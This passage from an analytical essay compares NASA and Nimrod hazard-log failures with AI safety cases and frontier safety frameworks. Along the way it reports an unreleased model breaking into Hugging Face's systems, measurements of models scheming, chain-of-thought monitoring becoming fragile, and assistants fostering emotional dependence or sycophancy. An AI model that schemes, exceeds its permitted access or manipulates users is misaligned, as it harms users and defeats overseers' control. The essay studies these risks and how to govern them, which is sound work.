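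In 1992 an even larger piece of foam caused the biggest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, and two NASA offices opened separate entries for it. One office closed its entry two days before the next flight by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The other closed its own because the foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue". These labels contradict each other, because NASA defines an accepted risk as a real threat that people understand, can't completely eliminate and consider unlikely to recur, and a non-issue as something that poses no threat to the crew or vehicle. Neither label was justified. Foam kept coming off, and according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA didn't fully understand why.

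NASA took foam strikes less seriously as they became familiar. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, as shuttles kept landing safely, NASA gradually came to class the strikes as "in-family", its term for problems it had met, analysed and understood before, and to treat them as a matter of maintenance between flights. In October 2002 another piece of the foam ramp broke off and hit a booster, and the minutes of the mission's management team record no discussion of it. Columbia took off three months later. Safety staff did not prevent this, since they "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support", according to the Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes*.

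### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, called this process the "normalization of deviance". NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that people gradually come to see an anomaly as normal. In the case of the O-rings, the designers expected no hot gas to touch them. After damage in 1984, engineers calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Managers accepted that margin of about 5% and kept flying.

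Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", the loss of information between the layers of an organisation. After the coldest flight before Challenger's last, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. NASA's most senior review received only a one-page chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) applied her phrase to the Nimrod, whose fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm.

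Safe flights are weak evidence when a disaster is fairly unlikely on any one of them, though each one seemed to support the redefinition. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle program's 25th. A vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight would have a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared relying on past safe flights to playing Russian roulette.

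Vaughan takes a generous view of the managers, arguing that they followed their organisation's rules and sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. Her critics doubt this, and the commission had already concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, as *Power to Explore* notes. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really managers using their power to overrule their engineers.

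The slow change in what counted as acceptable damage supports Vaughan, since engineers took part in it and offered calculations at each step. The closure supports Perrow. Russell didn't think the problem had become normal and was working to fix it, but he asked NASA to close the entries because a more powerful organisation had asked him to. The distinction affects the remedy, since an outsider's view may help people who have sincerely got used to a problem, while people who know about it and feel unable to object need protection from whoever is pressing them.

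Hindsight also makes the term "normalised deviance" easy to overuse. Engineers regularly accept small anomalies after studying them, and most cause no trouble. An accepted anomaly looks like normalised deviance after an accident, so the term does little to help engineers decide beforehand which anomalies to worry about.

### What three disasters can show

Investigators read these logs closely because people had died. Nobody has studied the logs of aircraft that flew safely until retirement as carefully, and some may have been just as bad. Suppose three-quarters of all aircraft types had a log full of open hazards. Then about three-quarters of the types that crashed would have one too, even if the state of the log had no effect on safety.

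The inquiries rest on more than this coincidence. Haddon-Cave traced one hazard from design through log entry and sign-off to the fire, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is good evidence about the Nimrod, but it doesn't show how often a bad closure leads to harm. The Challenger entries are weaker evidence, since the launch might well have gone ahead with them open. The cases are best used as examples of how a concern can leave a list while the problem remains.

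Many of those ways have little to do with rubber or foam. A presenter can leave open items out of a summary, a manager who wants a shorter list can press for closures, and two offices can close the same concern for incompatible reasons. All of this could happen to an entry on emotional dependence, probably more easily, because such an entry rarely has a failed test to explain away.

Unlike NASA, the assistant's company may never have an accident that prompts an inquiry into its closed entries. Foam eventually broke a shuttle's wing, and investigators could then work backwards to the entries NASA had closed. If the assistant's company wrongly closes the entry on dependence, some users will see a little less of their friends each year, and each case will have other possible explanations, such as a new job or a move. Journalists, courts or outside researchers may expose some wrong closures,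 especially of a measurable concern such as the dialect gap. But a lack of scandals is even weaker evidence of safety than a run of successful flights, because a shuttle crew's death is impossible to miss.

The word "deviance" is also harder to apply to a value-laden concern, because a change of standard may be drift or learning. NASA had a written rule that the tank mustn't shed debris, so anyone could see how far practice had moved from it. But suppose the assistant's staff once banned all expressions of fondness and now allow them. They may have grown used to something manipulative, or they may have listened to users who take the remarks as a joke. An outsider can't tell which from the new standard alone, but can look for a dated decision with reasons. If there isn't one, drift is more likely.

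### An audit of 40 closures

Suppose an internal auditor reads all 40 entries that the assistant's company closed over two years, across all its products. The monthly report to management gives only the total number of closures. She sorts them by what actually happened and compares the log with old backups to find deletions. The figures are invented.

| What happened | Technical | Value-laden | Total |
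|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated with evidence | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted, with a signature and reasons | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Transferred | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Merged | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reclassified | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lapsed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The audit found evidence of mitigation for 60% of the closed technical entries and 20% of the closed value-laden ones. If the kind of concern made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 2% of such audits.

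Staff did not necessarily mishandle the other 80% of the value-laden entries. A signed decision may be the best outcome available for a moral dispute such as the one over the messages. The auditor therefore counts a closed entry as accounted for if it has evidence of mitigation or a signed acceptance, or if another team is still working on it.

Checking that last condition takes a few phone calls. Of the seven transferred entries, only three are still live with the receiving team: both technical entries and one of the five value-laden ones. On a burn-down chart, all seven had counted as zero since the day they moved. The policy team had set aside one of the other four, on political steering, for a strategy paper that nobody wrote. Another team had dissolved in a reorganisation. A third had closed its entry as "out of scope", and a fourth had sent its entry back to someone who had since left.

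NASA's Crew Safety Panel disappeared in a similar way. From 1974 it looked for dangers to shuttle crews, but after its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that took over neither its members nor its functions. According to the Presidential Commission, the shuttle programme then had no focal point for flight safety.

With the live transfers included, the auditor can account for 21 of the 25 technical closures (84%) and six of the 15 value-laden ones (40%). Somebody has to reread the other 13, nine of which are value-laden. Not all 13 are wrong; one of the reclassified entries, for instance, may have been a false alarm.

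### Checks on closure

The easiest improvement is to report closures by reason instead of as a single total. If the monthly report had done this, managers would have seen that five of the 15 value-laden concerns had gone to other teams. The sender should keep a transferred entry open until the recipient replies with a new entry number and an owner. When staff record a mitigation, they should also state whether it removes the hazard or only repairs the harm, as the mitigation in NASA's 1983 foam entry did.

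An entry's age at closure can show whether staff closed it because of a deadline. Suppose the company's managers receive a list of all entries older than six months. The auditor finds that staff closed nine of the 13 unaccounted-for entries in the two weeks before they would have appeared on it. This resembles what happened at Marshall in December 1985 and gives her a reason to read those nine entries first, though it doesn't prove that anyone acted in bad faith.

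Staff reopened three of the 25 technical entries within a year and none of the 15 value-laden ones. This is probably because a faulty technical fix causes error messages, while a wrong decision about dependence produces nothing that would make anyone look again. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the value-laden closures were sounder. To test them, the auditor picks five of the 15 at random and gives them to a colleague who had no part in closing them. If the colleague would reopen two, the total that need reopening could be anywhere from two to 12, which justifies reading the other ten.

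The person who closes an entry shouldn't be its owner. At Marshall, Mulloy both imposed and waived launch constraints on the boosters he managed. The center's safety office had little independence either, since its head reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development.

Separating the people who own entries from those who close them isn't enough, though. If Mulloy's testimony is right, record-keepers, not owners, closed the O-ring entries. They acted on a letter from the contractor and had no duty to judge whether the problem was solved. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems but signed without reading. The Ministry of Defence's rule that only an administrator may close a hazard prevents casual changes, but an administrator could also close one without checking that the problem was solved.

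The person who closes an entry therefore has to know the subject and be free to refuse. As a simple safeguard, they can write two sentences in their own words, one on what remains wrong and one on what would make them reopen the entry. Anyone whose dissent is recorded in the entry should hear about the closure beforehand. In the case of the messages, that would be the staff psychologist, who is most likely to notice if the reasons for closing are poor.

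### The objection that checks breed "paper safety"

All these checks produce more records, but the Nimrod already had plenty. Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for a culture in which documents take the place of real safety. He described military safety cases that consultants had padded to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor". These safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, saying that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was happening in practice.

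Paperwork can also take time away from repairs. In October 1985 Thiokol's Robert Ebeling, whose colleagues were trying to fix the O-rings, began a report with "HELP!" and complained, "We are creating more instructional paper than engineering data." Two months later his company gave the 17 reasons for closing the problem.

The objection is serious for value-laden concerns because staff can write about them at length without changing the product. If managers reward a high share of closures "with evidence", teams will attach studies that have little to do with the concern. A count such as the auditor's 60% against 20% would then improve without making users better off.

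Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry rename them "Risk Cases", write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, keep them short and easy to understand, and support each one with a single risk register. In a December 2009 statement, also titled *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, still treats the safety case as good practice in its manual, *MASSC*, which makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risks.

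By that standard, the auditor should do less checking and choose more carefully what to check. Checking the 13 unaccounted-for closures at half an hour each would take about a day, and most of the 15 technical entries with test results need only a quick look. Customer support staff should help her because they hear from users every day, much as the Nimrod's ground crews saw the aircraft every day.

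She should test the product as well as the record. She can open an account, switch the messages on, tell the assistant she wants to cut down, then stay away for a few days and see whether a message arrives. If one does, the company has broken a condition of the acceptance, even if the form is complete.

If nothing comes, she still can't conclude the director was right to allow the messages. But she can ask the psychologist whether she still objects, and give the director the answer before the acceptance expires on 31 January.

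## What AI safety cases do with ethical claims and unresolved doubts

The safety director signed a decision about one feature, but to release a whole new model, her company has to show that the model is safe enough. AI companies have begun to plan safety cases for this purpose. While a hazard log lists problems one at a time, a safety case combines the company's answers into a single argument, so one unanswered doubt can undermine the conclusion.

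Suppose the company's top claim is that the new model poses "no unacceptable risk of catastrophic misuse". The wording is typical. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk, and in *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues ask developers to show that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

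Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of boxes and arrows from the University of York. They split the top claim into narrower sub-claims that together should establish it, and they end each branch with a reference to evidence, such as a test report. Side boxes define the terms and describe how people will use the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

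The argument is defeasible, which means it gives good reasons for the conclusion but new information could still overturn it. A defeater is a doubt that would overturn the argument if it proved correct. The doubt may be that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the claim doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound. Here is part of the company's case, with invented details.

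| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives novices little help in making a biological weapon. | Novices with the model planned no better than novices with a search engine. | The volunteers had two days, but an attacker could take months. | Open |
| Safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests. | Testers got past them in 3 of 2,000 attempts. | Every tester wrote in English. | Eliminated: a second round in 12 languages gave a similar rate. |
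| Staff would notice an attacker who got through. | Staff caught 19 of 20 staged attacks. | They knew that a test was under way. | Open |

The company could address the doubt about the volunteers by running a longer trial, or it could narrow the claim to attackers who have only two days. The narrower claim would be true but nearly useless. The company could also release the model and accept the remaining risk. Goal Structuring Notation has a symbol for claims that still need support, so a reader can see which branches of the argument are unfinished.

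John Goodenough and colleagues, who built a method around defeaters, express confidence as the number eliminated out of the number identified, which here is one out of three. This count has the same weakness as a count of open register entries. The company could add seven trivial doubts, eliminate them all and report eight out of ten, even though either of the two doubts still open could invalidate the safety case.

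### How the top claim excludes a concern

The staff psychologist reads the draft and wants to add a defeater about companion mode, which she thinks exploits lonely people. She is allowed to add one, but there is no claim to attach it to, because every claim in the table could be true even if she is right about the messages. The company therefore doesn't need to answer her objection in this argument.

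Her concern is not "catastrophic" because Clymer and colleagues count billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, and lost friendships would never reach that threshold, however many users lost them. It is not "misuse" either, since people who use companion mode are using the product as the company intended.

The claim also favours one side of the company's unsettled dispute about how much to scan private conversations. If staff read more of them, they will catch more staged attacks and the third sub-claim will look stronger, but the loss of privacy won't weaken any claim in the case. An author who wants a convincing argument therefore has a reason to increase scanning.

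Narrowing a claim is often sensible, because nobody could finish a safety case about every possible harm. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They leave some risks unaddressed if they draw it too small, and have to answer for risks they can't control if they draw it too large. Long adds that engineers usually focus on harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. Emotional dependence would therefore fit a conventional safety case better than this one, as long as the engineers counted psychological harm, which Feakins and colleagues say they increasingly do.

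The company can keep its narrow claim and still show where it tracks the risks that the claim leaves out. Beside the top claim it could write, "This case does not cover emotional dependence. See register entry 14, owned by the head of user research and accepted until 31 January." A reader who looked up the entry and found nothing would know that the company had stopped tracking the concern. The company should also quote the claim in full when it announces the result, because "the safety case found the model safe" suggests that somebody has checked everything.

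### What frontier AI has left out of the method

Feakins and colleagues at York argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice that makes it useful. Their main complaint is that most authors in frontier AI write about the decision to deploy, whereas engineers in aviation or nuclear power begin the case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The frontier AI authors essentially argue that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their design, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence.

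Training on users' ratings may reward clingy replies that foster emotional dependence, and the decision to use those ratings comes months before release. A company that kept its safety case from the start of development would have to record why it chose them and whether anyone objected. A test at release could show that the model is clingy, but by then fixing it might require an expensive new training run.

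Feakins and colleagues also ask which hazards belong in a safety case and who decides. Developers agree that giving a model the wrong goal is hazardous, but that leaves open whether it counts only when it could cost billions of dollars. Authors who define harm as catastrophe leave out sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, though it could reinforce prejudice or cause psychological harm.

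Some arguments also have gaps in their logic. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for models that might help with cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reader would look in that argument for the assumption that a test resembles real life.

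Feakins and colleagues are more positive about hazard logs, which they think AI companies are well placed to keep because these companies already publish test results, posts about safety concerns and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards. But a system card describes one model at release, whereas a log entry keeps its number, owner and status from one model to the next until somebody closes it. If a company discussed sycophancy in one card and omitted it from the next, a reader couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problem or just stopped reporting it.

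A harder problem is the lack of derived safety requirements, which are specific requirements that engineers work out from a general obligation. Carmakers can start from an industry standard, ISO 26262, and British offshore operators from regulations of 1992. AI developers have no equivalent, and Feakins and colleagues count this among the greatest difficulties in writing their safety cases. The gap is even wider for value-laden concerns. Engineers can use the IEEE 7000 process to turn freedom to leave into a test of how the assistant handles goodbyes, but no regulator or industry body has decided how many clingy replies are acceptable.

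They also raise the problem that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of that harm would seem to be infinite, and so would the risk. They suggest applying ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the rule that British employers must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so somebody would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe. That is a highly contested value judgement, and a good safety case would record who made it.

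Feakins and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to keep smaller harms in view. The top claim of their sample argument is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and the argument covers weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. In another example, developers use human ratings to train a model not to help with weapons. This can make the model more sycophantic, and the risk's owner "may then choose" to accept that. The example is only a sketch and covers the acceptance in a single sentence, but it shows how a measure against a catastrophe can create an ethical problem that somebody then accepts.

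### Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) make the top claim that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They define this to mean that nobody the system affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

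Four principles from medical ethics support the claim. Beneficence requires the system to benefit the people it affects, and non-maleficence requires it to do them no unjustified harm. Respect for autonomy requires that it doesn't unduly limit their control over their lives. Justice requires a fair distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's control. Transparency has a supporting role, since people need information about the system and the decisions behind it to judge the rest of the argument.

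The team draws up three tables that show what each group gains, what risks it bears and how the system limits that group's control. Porter and colleagues put the tables through three checks rather than adding them up. They illustrate the checks with an imagined robotaxi service that carries passengers from a railway station around part of a city.

The team first looks for combinations of roles that are unacceptable whatever the total benefit. No group may bear only risk, and anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must get more benefit or some compensation. The system also may not unduly restrict the autonomy of people who bear its risks. The service might fail this check if pedestrians faced the danger of a collision and gained nothing, or if taxi drivers lost their jobs. If the team can't remove such a combination by changing the product or its surroundings, the working assumption is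 that the service shouldn't go ahead.

It then addresses whether the service would entrench existing inequality. Disabled passengers may be unable to use the cars, and poorer residents may have to travel further to find affordable transport. Both could happen even if the average resident were better off.

Finally, the team and the people affected, or their representatives, try to agree on what remains. They use a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, moving back and forth between their intuitions about the case, general principles and practical facts, and adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept a compromise they strongly object to. In the robotaxi example, they might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse, that the operator protects passengers' privacy, and that the taxi drivers get retraining or other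 work.

Applying the pattern would have led to a different decision about companion mode from the one the safety director signed. The messages fail the check on roles because users' friends bear risk without benefiting, which was also the problem under Hansson's test. The company would have to change the messages, perhaps by having the assistant suggest that a user call a friend. It could also pass the check by redrawing the groups. If it counted "users and their families" as a single group, that group would both gain and lose, and the table would no longer show the problem.

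The pattern also does not resolve the hardest disagreement. The psychologist would reject the messages and consider her objection reasonable, while the head of product would consider it paternalistic. Porter and colleagues suggest imagining that one doesn't know which affected person one will be. This "veil of ignorance" might stop the head of product from favouring his own revenue, but two people behind it could still disagree about whether comfort from a program is worth having. Porter and colleagues leave open how to set tolerable levels of psychological harm and what makes a limit on autonomy undue.

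They presented the pattern as a conceptual model and left trials with real systems for later. Several of them have kept working on the idea. In 2025, Habli, McDermid and other colleagues published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but its model argument has no branch for justice or autonomy. The ethical pattern has therefore influenced research on safety cases more clearly than it has influenced the arguments proposed for frontier models.

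### Dissent, vetoes and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes using safety cases before a model exists. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and nuclear plants don't have.

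卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the post. The team responsible for a training run writes the case. A colleague who did not help write it then produces a dissent report, identifying any flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

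In September, OpenAI described these steps as recommendations that it was putting into practice internally and expected to revise. It was still preparing the framework that would codify them. An outsider can't tell from this which steps already bind a training team. But OpenAI has shown that it will stop a run. It had earlier reported pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened their research environments and extended their monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time of that announcement.

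The dissent report is the most useful of the three steps for a value-laden doubt. The psychologist could write that rewarding affectionate replies exploits lonely users, and the training team would have to answer her in writing. The team could disagree, but her objection would stay on record beside its reply. The dissenter should also be free to attack the top claim. A simple way to ensure this is to ask, "What harm could this model do even if every claim in the case is true?"

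A veto suits moral doubts because a reviewer who thinks a training method is wrong can stop it without scoring how wrong it is. But three vetoes offer less protection than they seem to. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judged independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things.

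The rule on pauses is harder to adapt, because engineers can discover a security hole at a specific time, but nobody discovers in the same way that it is wrong to exploit loneliness. The company would have to name the events that would trigger a pause, such as a study finding that users are losing friends, or a second dissent from someone with relevant expertise. Otherwise a moral objection, however strong, might never lead to one.

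Written dissent also depends on employees not being afraid to write it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the time it published the guidelines. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme, and another, Tomek Korbak, had worked on the cyberattack template. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI's handling of the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms. OpenAI defended the firings, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three have an interest in their own account, and they don't say that OpenAI fired them for criticising a safety case. Even so, the firings may make their former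 colleagues more cautious about what they write in dissent reports.

### Where published doubts have gone

Feakins and colleagues list 13 examples of safety-case research and company policy, and report that none of the research had been formally peer reviewed. Several are sketches or templates for systems that don't exist yet, so no owner has to resolve the doubts in them. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, ended a 2025 paper by asking how far current training methods encourage models to deceive. That question is on a list of open research problems, where it doesn't delay any release. Feakins and colleagues think it belongs in a safety case.

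Other doubts concern real models. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining scheming may be part of the residual risk the developer accepts. If outsiders have to infer that the developer accepted this risk, they have no stated reasons to examine and no date when the acceptance expires.

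Developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and a safety case that depends on monitoring may assume that they can go on doing so. That assumption has become more doubtful. Korbak and colleagues write that such monitoring is getting harder, and quote OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They want companies to avoid any development that makes monitoring harder while safety depends on it.

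The doubts about OpenAI's research environments had the clearest effect, because the company stopped training while staff worked on them. It did so before publishing its guidelines, so a company doesn't need a safety case to act on a doubt. All these examples concern whether people can keep control of a model, and the researchers involved broadly want the same outcome. Someone who raised a doubt about companion mode, however, would face colleagues who think the product is good for people.

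### Do explicit arguments expose gaps or hide them?

Supporters of safety cases say that writing an argument down makes its weak points visible. A manager who read only that "tests found little risk of misuse" would not learn that the volunteers had two days. A tree of claims would include the assumption that two days were enough, so a critic could point to it. Porter and colleagues add that people without specialist knowledge can follow such an argument, which matters if those affected are to challenge it.

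Critics reply that the people who write the case also choose its claim and then look for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. Even an honest author can have this bias. In the invented case, the company eliminated the doubt about English, which needed only another round of tests, and left open the two that might have changed its decision about the release.

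Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should publish reports on risk instead of safety cases, because safety cases have bad effects on how people reason. Feakins and colleagues think this describes safety cases done badly. They argue that engineers who gather evidence about risks throughout development can still change the design when the evidence reveals a problem, rather than merely defend a finished product. This is a good reply to the complaint that safety cases come too late, but engineers who have spent two years on a model may be even more attached to it than those who first see it at the end.

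Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that the method can work for dangerous models. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that such a model is safe, so reviewers will rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. The likely result is "safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. He would prefer direct limits, such as banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research. His argument is stronger for ethical claims, because reviewers agree even less on what a good case for them looks like. It is weaker as an objection to writing safety cases at all, since a company can use one to find problems without treating it as permission to proceed.

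One remedy for confirmation bias is to commission an opposing argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to use the term carefully, but it doesn't show that having a second author argue the opposing side is a bad idea. OpenAI's dissent report has much the same purpose as a risk case.

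Outside readers could help too, but Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that they can't confirm that the system a laboratory tested is the one they are using, or that the transcripts are complete. If the laboratory showed them 2,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, for example, they would have to trust that it hadn't left out another 100.

This obstacle is smaller for the moral parts of an argument. Outsiders don't need access to a developer's servers to judge whether "adults may choose their own company" is a good enough reason to send the messages. A developer that has to keep its test data secret can still publish what it left out of the top claim, why, and what objections its own staff raised.

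## What AI companies' frontier safety frameworks have completed, moved and retired

If the assistant's company writes "this case does not cover emotional dependence" beside its top claim, a reader will want to know where the company does cover it. Real companies face the same question on a larger scale because they use their frontier safety frameworks to decide which risks get the most careful attention. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published several versions of their frameworks, so outsiders can follow a concern from one version to the next, which they can't do with an internal register.

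### What the thresholds leave out

OpenAI has two frameworks with different thresholds. Its own rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets the threshold at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second threshold is at least a hundred times lower in dollars, but it excludes harm that builds up without an identifiable incident, such as a million users each losing a friend over three years.

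Criteria other than size also keep value-laden concerns off the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm itself must be severe, and it must be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. It must also be either felt immediately or impossible to feasibly repair.

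The dialect gap is easy to measure, but it isn't severe in this sense and engineers can narrow it. People disagree about whether AI systems can be harmed and have no agreed test for it. Dependence develops slowly and many users could recover from it, so it would probably fail the last criterion even if it affected half the world.

There is a good case for that criterion, since a company can respond to a slow harm after release but can't recall a virus. The argument only works if somebody keeps looking for the slow harm. OpenAI says its high bar gives the worst risks the attention they need, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The Nimrod inquiry's complaint about padded safety cases also supports a short list.

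A narrow scope can also hide a technical danger. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had used a guess about the model's abilities to decide whether to run checks that might have corrected the guess.

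### Where companies report the rest

Some of the excluded concerns appear in system cards. Anthropic began assessing the model's possible welfare in its cards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the cards also report tests for bias. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and published results in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also links to one of the company's studies on emotional well-being and one on bias.

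Reports written under a framework tend to follow its list of tracked risks. For example, the misuse assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes through the framework's domains one by one, starting with weapons and cyberattacks.

A test in a system card constrains a company less than a tracked category does. If OpenAI finds that a model has "High" biological capability, it must have adequate safeguards in place before release. Neither OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance nor Anthropic's welfare assessments came with a published score that would block a model's release, so a company can report on such a concern for years without having to decide anything about it.

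### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework and returns

OpenAI used to track one concern with a large value-laden part. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), persuasion stood beside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, with four levels of its own:

| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper |
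| High | As persuasive as somebody who can change the views of a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under its safety framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium risk or below after safeguards. Its recent models had reached medium by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, the company removed persuasion from the framework.

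The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive. It could look suspicious because one more step would have blocked releases, but the step from a newspaper column to a figure who can swing a national election is a long one. OpenAI also abolished the low and medium levels for every category at the same time, explaining that they had played no part in its decisions.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, but it didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. In 2023 it had described critical persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which sounds severe. Readers can't tell whether the company had changed its mind about the severity or was relying on another criterion.

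Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He also put it to OpenAI's o3 model, whose answer recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a "research category". OpenAI created these categories for risks that don't meet the five criteria but still need work, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons into one of them. OpenAI promises to keep developing tests and descriptions of the threat for each research category, with its Safety Advisory Group reviewing the results, but it made no such promise for persuasion.

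OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. These measures mostly control what people do with a released product, and none requires the company to test how persuasive a new model is before release.

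Other researchers continued to measure AI persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) found that a chatbot covertly arguing against users' views for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect evidently depends heavily on the setting, so a rule against political manipulation can't replace testing.

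OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The EU code requires companies to assess this risk, but California's law doesn't list it. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It estimates the probability and severity of the framework's other three risks but not of this one, and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

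That may be right for influence operations, which investigators can recognise from patterns across many accounts. It is less convincing for a private conversation between a lonely user and an assistant, where there is no campaign to detect. OpenAI published four levels of persuasiveness in 2023, so having none in 2026 is a step backwards.

### Manipulation at Google DeepMind

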